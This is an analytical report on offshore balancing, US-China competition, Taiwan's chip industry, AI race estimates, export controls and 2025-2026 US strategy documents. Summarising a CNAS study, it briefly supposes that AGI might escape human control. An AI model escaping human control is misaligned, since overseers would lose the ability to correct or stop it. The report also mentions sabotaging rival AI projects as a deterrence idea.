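Mearsheimer thinks a rational China will try to dominate Asia, and he is willing to have the United States damage China's economy. Walt thinks a rational China would hold back, and that trying to weaken it could provoke the bid for dominance that Washington fears. According to India's World's *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt ends the article by warning that war becomes much more likely if either country adopts the logic of offensive realism and misreads the other. His rule would permit chip controls that keep processors out of Chinese weapons, but not controls meant to hold down Chinese growth.

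Walt thinks the United States should be committed to Taiwan's defence, but he doesn't think the balance of power in Asia depends on the island. He argues that American credibility would not suffer if Taiwan freely chose to join China. A Chinese conquest would be a real setback for the United States, but he expects it would push other Asian states closer to Washington.

Walt then became less confident about the region as a whole. In *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, a Foreign Policy column from May, Walt (2026) said there had always been reasons to doubt that Chinese hegemony was a real possibility "until now". He had already complained in 2025 that trade wars with Asian partners undermined the coalition against China. AllMind AI's machine-written summary of the column, published under the same title, lists tariffs, cuts to science funding, a smaller diplomatic presence and the diversion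 of American forces to the Middle East. If the summary is accurate, Walt was reacting mainly to US actions, not to a sudden increase in Chinese power. In *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, a Brookings podcast, Czin and Hass (2026) raised the opposite possibility, that American decline could make things harder for Beijing by loosening constraints on its neighbours.

### How losing Taiwan's chips could lead to Chinese dominance

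Walt judged the loss of Taiwan by its effect on American alliances. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, were more concerned about computing power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their March 2025 paper is not about offshore balancing, but it describes how China might become dominant much faster than Mearsheimer and Walt thought possible. The reasoning runs through several chapters:

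1. The world depends on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, and many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade at 10 percent or more.
2. An invasion could cut off the supply of new chips. It would hurt the West much more than China, which invests as much in its own chip industry every year as the whole 2022 American subsidy law provides.
3. Computing power largely determines how capable AI systems are and how many of them a country can run. China could therefore gain a decisive advantage in AI.
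4. Sufficiently capable systems could take over AI research. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and the process might produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.
5. Superintelligence might produce weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines or stopping a retaliatory missile strike. The country that controlled it could dominate the others.

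McCallion's point that China could not run captured factories does not rebut this argument, which requires only that the West lose more than China. Export controls strengthen the argument's second step, because China has less to lose from an invasion if it already receives few Taiwanese chips.

The third step would take time, however, because an invasion would stop deliveries of new chips but leave existing ones running. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast from November, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or run by American companies, and about 15 percent was Chinese. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article from January, he put the shares at roughly 70 and 10 percent. By these estimates,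 the American stock was five to seven times as large as China's.

If the United States received no new chips after an invasion of Taiwan and China doubled its stock every year, China would catch up in 2.3 to 2.8 years. If China's stock grew by half each year, it would take 4 to 4.8 years. These figures are only illustrative. China would take longer to catch up if the United States got chips from factories outside Taiwan, and less time as existing US chips aged.

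Washington would probably see such a shift coming but might be unable to respond in time. Replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years, by the estimate McCallion cited, so China could catch up before the new factories opened if its own supply grew quickly. The chip supply therefore has to be secured before an invasion, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They want governments to subsidise chip factories at home, and do not present their argument as a reason to fight for Taiwan.

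The last two steps are harder to reconcile with the paper's main idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Hendrycks and colleagues think a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could achieve dominance. It might corrupt the project's training runs, hack its data centres or, in an extreme case, bomb them. If the threat of sabotage would restrain an American project, it should restrain a Chinese one too. An offshore balancer might like this deterrence because much of it requires no troops in Asia. But carrying out the threat could involve attacking a nuclear power on its own territory, and deterrence works only if intelligence agencies identify the right project in time.

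If the argument is sound, AI could weaken both obstacles that Walt thinks would defeat a Chinese bid for dominance in Asia. A coalition would be little help against a country whose weapons its members could not resist, and AI surveillance might make it easier to control a conquered population. But by the same reasoning, AI could also give the United States an advantage. Mearsheimer's fear of China begins with its population. If AI agents can do much of the work that people do now, population will matter less and chips will matter more, and the United States controls most of the chips.

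### Why an AI lead might not bring dominance

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen were much less worried in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026. They argue from restraint and defensive realism, and do not call their position offshore balancing. They say a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, and their main test is whether a China strengthened by AI would threaten American territory. They think nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so it could invest in AI at home, rely less on trade restrictions, and build partnerships with countries that supply chips and minerals. They also hope that drones and AI will allow a smaller military and a lower defence budget.

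Lonergan and Jensen's test is narrower than offshore balancing's. Mearsheimer and Walt wanted to stop a hegemon in Asia before it was free to threaten the Americas. An AI advantage too small to endanger California might still be large enough to intimidate Japan. Lonergan and Jensen also rely on nuclear deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could undermine. Layne had conceded in 1997 that new military technology might undermine it. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that the United States cannot easily replace Taiwan's chipmaking expertise, but they do not explain how it would keep access to that expertise during a war over the island.

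Kahl doubted that either country would win outright. He expected "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese firms sell cheaper systems around the world and put AI into machines and factories. He thought the Trump administration made this more likely in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the second most powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia.

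China could still dominate Asia in a world with two AI superpowers, because the best American models would not by themselves protect China's neighbours. China's strength in factories, which can also make weapons, may matter more to an offshore balancer than how its AI models compare with American ones. China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

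Jacob Stokes examined a wider range of outcomes in *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argued that the first country to build it would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to use AGI for valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, to gain wealth or power. AGI might raise economic output, extend a government's influence over information, or produce new military capabilities. It might also escape human control or cause political upheaval, leaving the country that built it weaker.

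Stokes considered situations in which the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, or both do. For an offshore balancer, the most dangerous situation is one in which only China has AGI. That situation might be brief or of limited use to China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* noted that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and expected competitors to replicate AGI just as they had nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the military advantages of being first are uncertain and easy to overstate.

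The nuclear comparison is less reassuring if AI speeds up its own development. At ten times today's pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the current rate. Whether that lead brings power would still depend on how quickly the country could turn new designs into weapons and factories. That takes longer than training a model, but it may take less time than an offshore balancer expects to have to respond.

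### How far behind China was by mid-2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models ranged from almost nothing to about eight months, largely because they measured different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web put the remaining performance gap at 2.7 percent, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The Asia Society put the lag at two to three months in spring 2026.

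Tests across a range of tasks showed a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Every frontier model in that period was American. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

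Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, compared differently with American models depending on the test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models in cyber tests. The cyber result is more relevant to an offshore balancer, because China could use those skills to disable a neighbour's power grid or military networks.

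The gap in computing power was larger than the gap in models and probably slower to close. In November 2025 Kahl said China was months behind in models and years behind in chips. The best Chinese-made chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web. Chinese companies had come close to the American frontier despite these disadvantages, so a lead in chips does not guarantee an equally large lead in models. It does let American companies serve more customers and run more AI agents at once. Sales of the H200 could narrow that advantage, and Kahl's estimates of computing power date from before any large deliveries could have reached China.

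### What would count as a warning

The 2016 premise that a bid for hegemony develops slowly enough to give warning still fits AI's physical infrastructure, because chip factories, power plants and large data centres take years to build. Hendrycks and colleagues also think satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres.

The premise fits less well once the chips are in place. Public tests cover only the models that companies release, and a government could keep a more capable system secret. Stokes warned that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor observable. A scientific advance could also upset military plans before the forces they call for are ready. OpenAI described a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American nuclear submarines first deployed, detection technology would be fifty years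 beyond the level expected when that submarine retired. Nobody knows whether progress will be that fast, but if it is, a policy of waiting for visible changes in the military balance could fail.

Some findings should therefore worry an offshore balancer more than others:

| Finding | Reason to act sooner? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of computing power rises quickly, mostly with its own chips | Yes | The United States would need years to respond, and export controls would have less effect. |
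| Chinese AI matches the best American systems at cyberattack or finding submarines | Yes | It could change whether China's neighbours and American forces can resist an attack. |
| AI greatly speeds up Chinese AI research | Yes, urgently | A lead of a few months could become a lead of several years. |
| Asian governments stop arming or loosen their ties with one another | Yes | The coalition that Walt relies on would be weakening, whatever happened in AI. |
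| A Chinese model leads a public ranking for website coding | No | The ranking measures a commercial skill, and the lead may be brief. |
| Cheap Chinese models win customers abroad | Not on its own | China would gain income and influence, but not military control of Asia. |

The United States can act sooner without sending more troops. American forces are already in Asia, and a garrison in Japan cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model. In most of these cases, an offshore balancer should start with chip factories, cyber defences and intelligence, and share AI systems with Japan and other neighbours so they can do more of the balancing. Reinforcements become useful when AI starts to change what Chinese ships, missiles and cyber units can do to those countries. Stokes wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, and to run an exercise on when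 and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first, which would be most useful if the warning came too late.

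## Allies, Taiwan and US chip policy in 2026

By 2026 the US government was pressing its allies to spend more on defence and encouraging chipmakers to build factories in America. An offshore balancer might want both well before China could dominate Asia. The second Trump administration set out its aims in two documents. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which came out in early December, covers foreign policy as a whole. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which followed on 23 January, covers the armed forces. (The Department of War is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.)

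### The administration's aims, region by region

The White House rejected global domination as an American goal and promised to prevent "the global, and in some cases even regional, domination of others". It did not say which cases it meant, but its plans for each region can be set beside those of Mearsheimer and Walt:

| Region | Mearsheimer and Walt in 2016 | The Trump administration in 2025 and 2026 |
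|---|---|---|
| Europe | No potential hegemon. Bring American forces home and let the Europeans run NATO. | No potential hegemon. Stay in NATO, but leave most of the conventional defence to the Europeans. |
| Persian Gulf | No potential hegemon. Move most forces back over the horizon. | Keep Gulf energy out of enemy hands and have partners do more, but remain ready to strike, as in Iran in June 2025. |
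| East Asia | China is a potential hegemon. Stay and organise its neighbours. | Prevent Chinese dominance, defend the islands off China's coast and press allies to spend more. |
| Western Hemisphere | Stay dominant. | Restore dominance, and guarantee access to Greenland and the Panama Canal. |

The administration's reasoning is closest to offshore balancing on Europe. The Department of War wrote that "Moscow is in no position to make a bid for European hegemony" and compared Russia's $2 trillion economy with the $26 trillion of NATO's non-US members. At their summit in The Hague, the allies had promised to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related security, including 3.5 percent on core military spending. On the department's figures, that 3.5 percent would be about $910 billion a year, nearly half of Russia's GDP. The administration wants allies in every region to meet the same spending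 standard.

In Asia the Pentagon plans a "denial defence" of the first island chain, which runs through Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. This means having forces strong enough to make an attack fail, rather than punishing it afterwards. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, called this the "primary focus of the U.S. armed forces" in an *Opening Statement* to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to Medill on the Hill's *New defense strategy prioritizes China as lawmakers question Middle East operations* (2026), he said the aim was "to prevent China from becoming the hegemon of the Indo-Pacific", wording that Mearsheimer and Walt could have used.

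The White House said Taiwan matters "partly" for its chips but "mostly" for its position, because the island gives direct access to a second chain of islands farther out and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. It made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch". It also said it would keep the longstanding declared US policy of not supporting unilateral changes to Taiwan's status by either Beijing or Taipei. It wanted to prevent the military balance from becoming so unfavorable that defending Taiwan would be impossible, an outcome Mearsheimer predicted in 2014.

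Readers disagreed about how firm the National Security Strategy was on Taiwan. Many American critics thought the administration had gone soft on China, but Lyle Goldstein, who directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, noted that an early Chinese assessment found the wording on Taiwan far stronger than in the past. In *The new National Security Strategy's dangerous language on Taiwan*, Goldstein (2026) complained that the White House had renounced global domination but had not applied the same logic to Taiwan. The Pentagon then left Taiwan out of its National Defense Strategy. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* nevertheless read the document's denial defence along the first island chain, which includes the Taiwan Strait, as a sign of continuing support. Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, and by July the Foreign Policy Research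 Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) described American policy towards Taiwan as "in flux".

The White House gave technology a larger role than Mearsheimer and Walt had in 2016. It listed American leadership in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing among the country's vital interests, and called economic and technological preeminence the surest way to prevent a major war in the long run. It wanted trade with China to continue in non-sensitive goods, but wanted the United States never to depend on an outside power for components essential to its defence or economy. The United States does not meet that standard, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips it uses.

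### Whether the policy is offshore balancing

Al Jundi's *Offshore Balancing Shifts in the United States' Global Military Role*, an article in an Emirati military magazine, applies the offshore balancing label most directly. It argues that the administration's demand that allies take charge of their own regions "closely aligns" with what Mearsheimer and Walt proposed. TRENDS Research & Advisory sees a mix of offshore balancing and American primacy, because the White House also wants the United States to stay ahead of all other countries in military, economic and technological power.

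E-International Relations' *The Mearsheimer Logic Underlying Trump's National Security Strategy* (2025) found Mearsheimer's theory in the strategy, specifically his idea that a regional hegemon tries to stop any other state from becoming one, but did not call the policy offshore balancing. It also doubted that the plan would work in Europe, where the administration was encouraging nationalist parties hostile to the European Union. Europe might be less able to resist Russia if those parties won, and a more united Europe might turn against Washington if they lost. Either result would be bad for a government that wants Europeans to take over the job of containing Russia.

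Walt (2025) had already rejected a broader version of the claim in *Donald Trump Will Never Be a Restrainer*, concluding that the president was neither a realist nor a restrainer, even if some of his statements and actions looked compatible with the label. Walt published this in September, before either strategy document appeared, and was judging Trump's conduct. Robert Blackwill of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *America Revived*, associated offshore balancing with restraint and treated "Trumpism" as a separate school, which depends on the president's personal preferences and values trade deals and quick diplomatic successes above the balance of power. George Beebe, in the Quincy Institute's *The 2025 NSS and Restraint*, thought the National Security Strategy matched the White House's description of it, which includes the phrase "restrained without being 'dovish'".

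The Stimson Center objected to the gap between words and actions, citing the threats against Greenland, the military presence in the Caribbean and a proposed defence budget of $1.5 trillion. That budget would be 5 percent of GDP, based on the White House's figure of about $30 trillion for the economy, and at least twice the share Layne wanted to spend in 1997. Stimson also argued that the United States must limit what it promises to do if it wants to shift the burden to allies. If Washington promises to hold the first island chain and strike targets anywhere, allies may conclude that their own efforts are optional.

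Much of this disagreement arises because Al Jundi compared two texts, whose regional reasoning is close, while Walt and Stimson looked at what the administration does, where the resemblance is much weaker. Stimson's point about allies also counts against Mearsheimer and Walt, since they too would keep American forces in Asia. The Pentagon's answer is for allies to take primary responsibility in Europe, the Middle East and Korea, while American forces lead against China and other Asian allies contribute more. Japan therefore has less reason than Germany to fear that nobody else will lead its defence.

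### What the Cold War suggests about export controls

The White House offered allies a bargain that includes chips. Countries that take on more of their own defence and "align their export controls with ours" could receive better commercial terms, shared technology and help with buying weapons. The United States tried something similar from 1949 to 1994, when it worked with Japan and most of its NATO allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

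Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, compare CoCom's history with the American controls on China. In both cases the United States had a technological lead over its main rival and needed other suppliers to help protect that lead. They argue that cooperation was easier during the Cold War, when the allies saw a clearer threat and the Soviet Union, unlike China today, was not central to the world economy. The problems that arose even then are therefore likely to be worse now.

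They found that export controls spread beyond their original targets. CoCom's members meant to restrict only military technology, but many products have both civilian and military uses, and a country's civilian industry also supports its armed forces. American officials also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and American politicians competed to look tough. In the 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, which was much harder to classify as civilian or military. One official report even recommended restricting computers for commercial use, because familiarity with them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Longer lists of controlled goods were harder to enforce and gave suppliers more reason to cheat.

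CoCom also failed to keep some restricted goods from the Soviet Union. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make the propellers. The Soviet Union obtained other goods through smuggling, spies and third countries. Lind and Mastanduno think it fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of what it got, whereas Chinese companies can make good use of the technology they obtain. Huawei, which American commentators had described as crippled by sanctions, recovered and developed its own operating system.

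Third, CoCom's members distrusted one another, and Washington's attempts to enforce its rules on foreign companies caused political crises with friendly governments. Lind and Mastanduno expect the same problems again, because the United States has more at stake than its partners in the contest with China, while companies in Europe and East Asia have more to lose from reduced trade.

Buck-passing relies on China's neighbours having a greater interest than the United States in stopping China, which may not be true of chip controls. Japan surely cares more than the United States about whether China can attack Japan, but it may care less about whether American or Chinese companies lead in AI. An offshore balancer can therefore expect Japan to be more willing to buy missiles than to give up sales of chipmaking machines. Lind and Mastanduno think the partners' agreement will hold only if Washington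 keeps its export controls selective and avoids punishing friendly countries for weak enforcement.

Their history does not show that controls are useless. They cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, although the CIA soon found that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected. They acknowledge that CoCom's effect is hard to separate from that of Soviet inefficiency. A two-year delay may also matter more in AI than it did in Cold War electronics, if AI begins to speed up its own development.

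### The rules on chips for China, and Taiwan's own plan

When Lind and Mastanduno were writing, the second Trump administration was still tightening the controls. It had restricted more Chinese firms and was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to limit the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. In December 2025 it loosened the controls on chips by agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The general ban remained. In June 2026, sellers still needed Washington's explicit permission to ship advanced AI chips or servers containing them to China, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg reporting.

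The H200 decision shows that Washington can loosen export controls as well as expand them. But it could cause the kind of jealousy among allies that troubled CoCom, because Washington was asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up business in China while letting an American company sell there.

Sending AI chips to China without permission broke American rules but was not a crime in Taiwan, so Taiwanese prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers with other offences, such as forging documents. The first known detentions were in May 2026. Taiwan had blacklisted some Chinese companies in 2025, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Officials were now considering controls on sales to all customers in China, which would let prosecutors charge people with chip smuggling itself.

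IntelliNews described a plan that Taipei had not yet adopted, despite the article's headline. Taiwan had agreed in principle during trade negotiations to follow the American approach, and would probably restrict chips above certain levels of processing power. As of 12 June, the two governments had not yet settled those levels or approved a final deal. Officials in Taipei had earlier been uneasy about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, and they expected Beijing to respond.

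The delay supports Lind and Mastanduno's argument about unequal stakes. Taiwan has more to fear from Chinese military power than any other major chip producer, yet its government moved towards a full set of controls only under American pressure. Taiwan may also have a security reason to hesitate, since selling fewer chips to China would weaken the silicon shield.

### Whether dependence on Taiwan is a reason to defend it

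While the two governments discussed sales to China, TSMC was moving some of its production to the United States. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that the company would invest another $100 billion in factories and chip packaging in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, as Voice of America (2026) reported. In December 2025 Washington had also launched Pax Silica, an initiative to build secure chip supply chains with friendly countries. Its declaration had 25 signatories by November 2026, among them Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain and the European Union. The State Department listed Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant" because it did not sign the declaration but supported its principles through a separate joint statement with the United States.

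Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in Foreign Affairs on 3 November that American AI still depends on the island. He cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of the AI industry as a cake with five layers, made up of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin wrote that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to achieve this. He also responded to Trump's repeated claim that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, arguing that Taiwanese factories lowered American companies' costs and let them concentrate on design and research.

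In the passages Voice of America quoted, Lin asked for cooperation, not troops. The State Department's reply was friendly but careful. A spokesperson praised Taiwan as the United States' fourth-largest trading partner and welcomed TSMC's investment, but did not repeat Lin's word "indispensable".

A week later, Goldstein (2026) argued in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify going to war with a nuclear-armed China that cares intensely about the island. He welcomed the Arizona factories but feared that the investment might come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection.

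Goldstein's conclusion is easier to defend than his worry about Arizona. Factories there should reduce what Americans would lose in a Taiwan war, which weakens the economic case for a guarantee. On the McKinsey and RAND figures, a guarantee has to reduce the chance of an attack by 31 to 48 percent to break even. If new factories halved the chip loss, the required reduction would rise to between 48 and 65 percent. The halving is an assumption, and the factories would reduce the loss by less if they still relied on engineers and research in Taiwan. Political support for a guarantee may also not fall with the economic case, since TSMC's American workers and customers would have a stake in the company's survival.

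Relocating chipmaking would also leave the US dependent on Taiwanese companies for other work. They assemble Nvidia's processors into servers, and they build many of the world's consumer electronics, often in factories in China. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Needs a Secure Taiwan, Not Just Its Semiconductors* (2024) quoted a warning from the Financial Times that a war could leave Americans with home-made chips "and no devices to put them in".

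Heritage's main argument, however, was about geography, so building chip factories in Arizona would not address it. Heritage noted that half the world's container ships passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, and that Japan depends on the surrounding sea lanes for nearly all its energy. If China held Taiwan, Heritage argued, it could break through the first island chain, send forces into the Pacific and try to push the American military out of Asia. Of all the arguments for defending Taiwan, this is the closest to Mearsheimer's, because it concerns Chinese hegemony rather than the price of electronics.

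The shipping figures are the weaker part of the argument. The strait lies between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland, so China can threaten ships there without owning the island, and most of them could sail east of Taiwan instead at some extra cost. The military point is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't establish that losing Taiwan would give China control of the region. Walt expects a conquest to drive China's other neighbours closer to Washington.

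Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, would give up the position that Heritage wants to hold. In *A Second Island Chain Strategy for Asia*, Kavanagh (2026) argued in September that the United States has two interests in Asia worth protecting by force: its own territory and its access to markets and trade routes. She wants Washington to state clearly that it will not intervene over Taiwan, and to replace its defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines with narrower partnerships. Of the roughly 90,000 American personnel in the region, most soldiers and marines would leave. The remaining forces would move to bases farther from China, with most changes complete by 2030 and the rest by 2035. Her plan is much closer to Layne's 1997 proposal than to what Mearsheimer and Walt wanted for Asia.

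Kavanagh would move American forces back to the second island chain because she thinks bases in the first are too exposed to Chinese attack. The White House wants to keep Taiwan out of Chinese hands on the grounds that the island gives direct access to the second chain. If it does, a Chinese conquest of Taiwan would make the second chain harder to hold. But if the bases are as exposed as Kavanagh thinks, the United States may lose the forces it keeps in the first chain without saving Taiwan.
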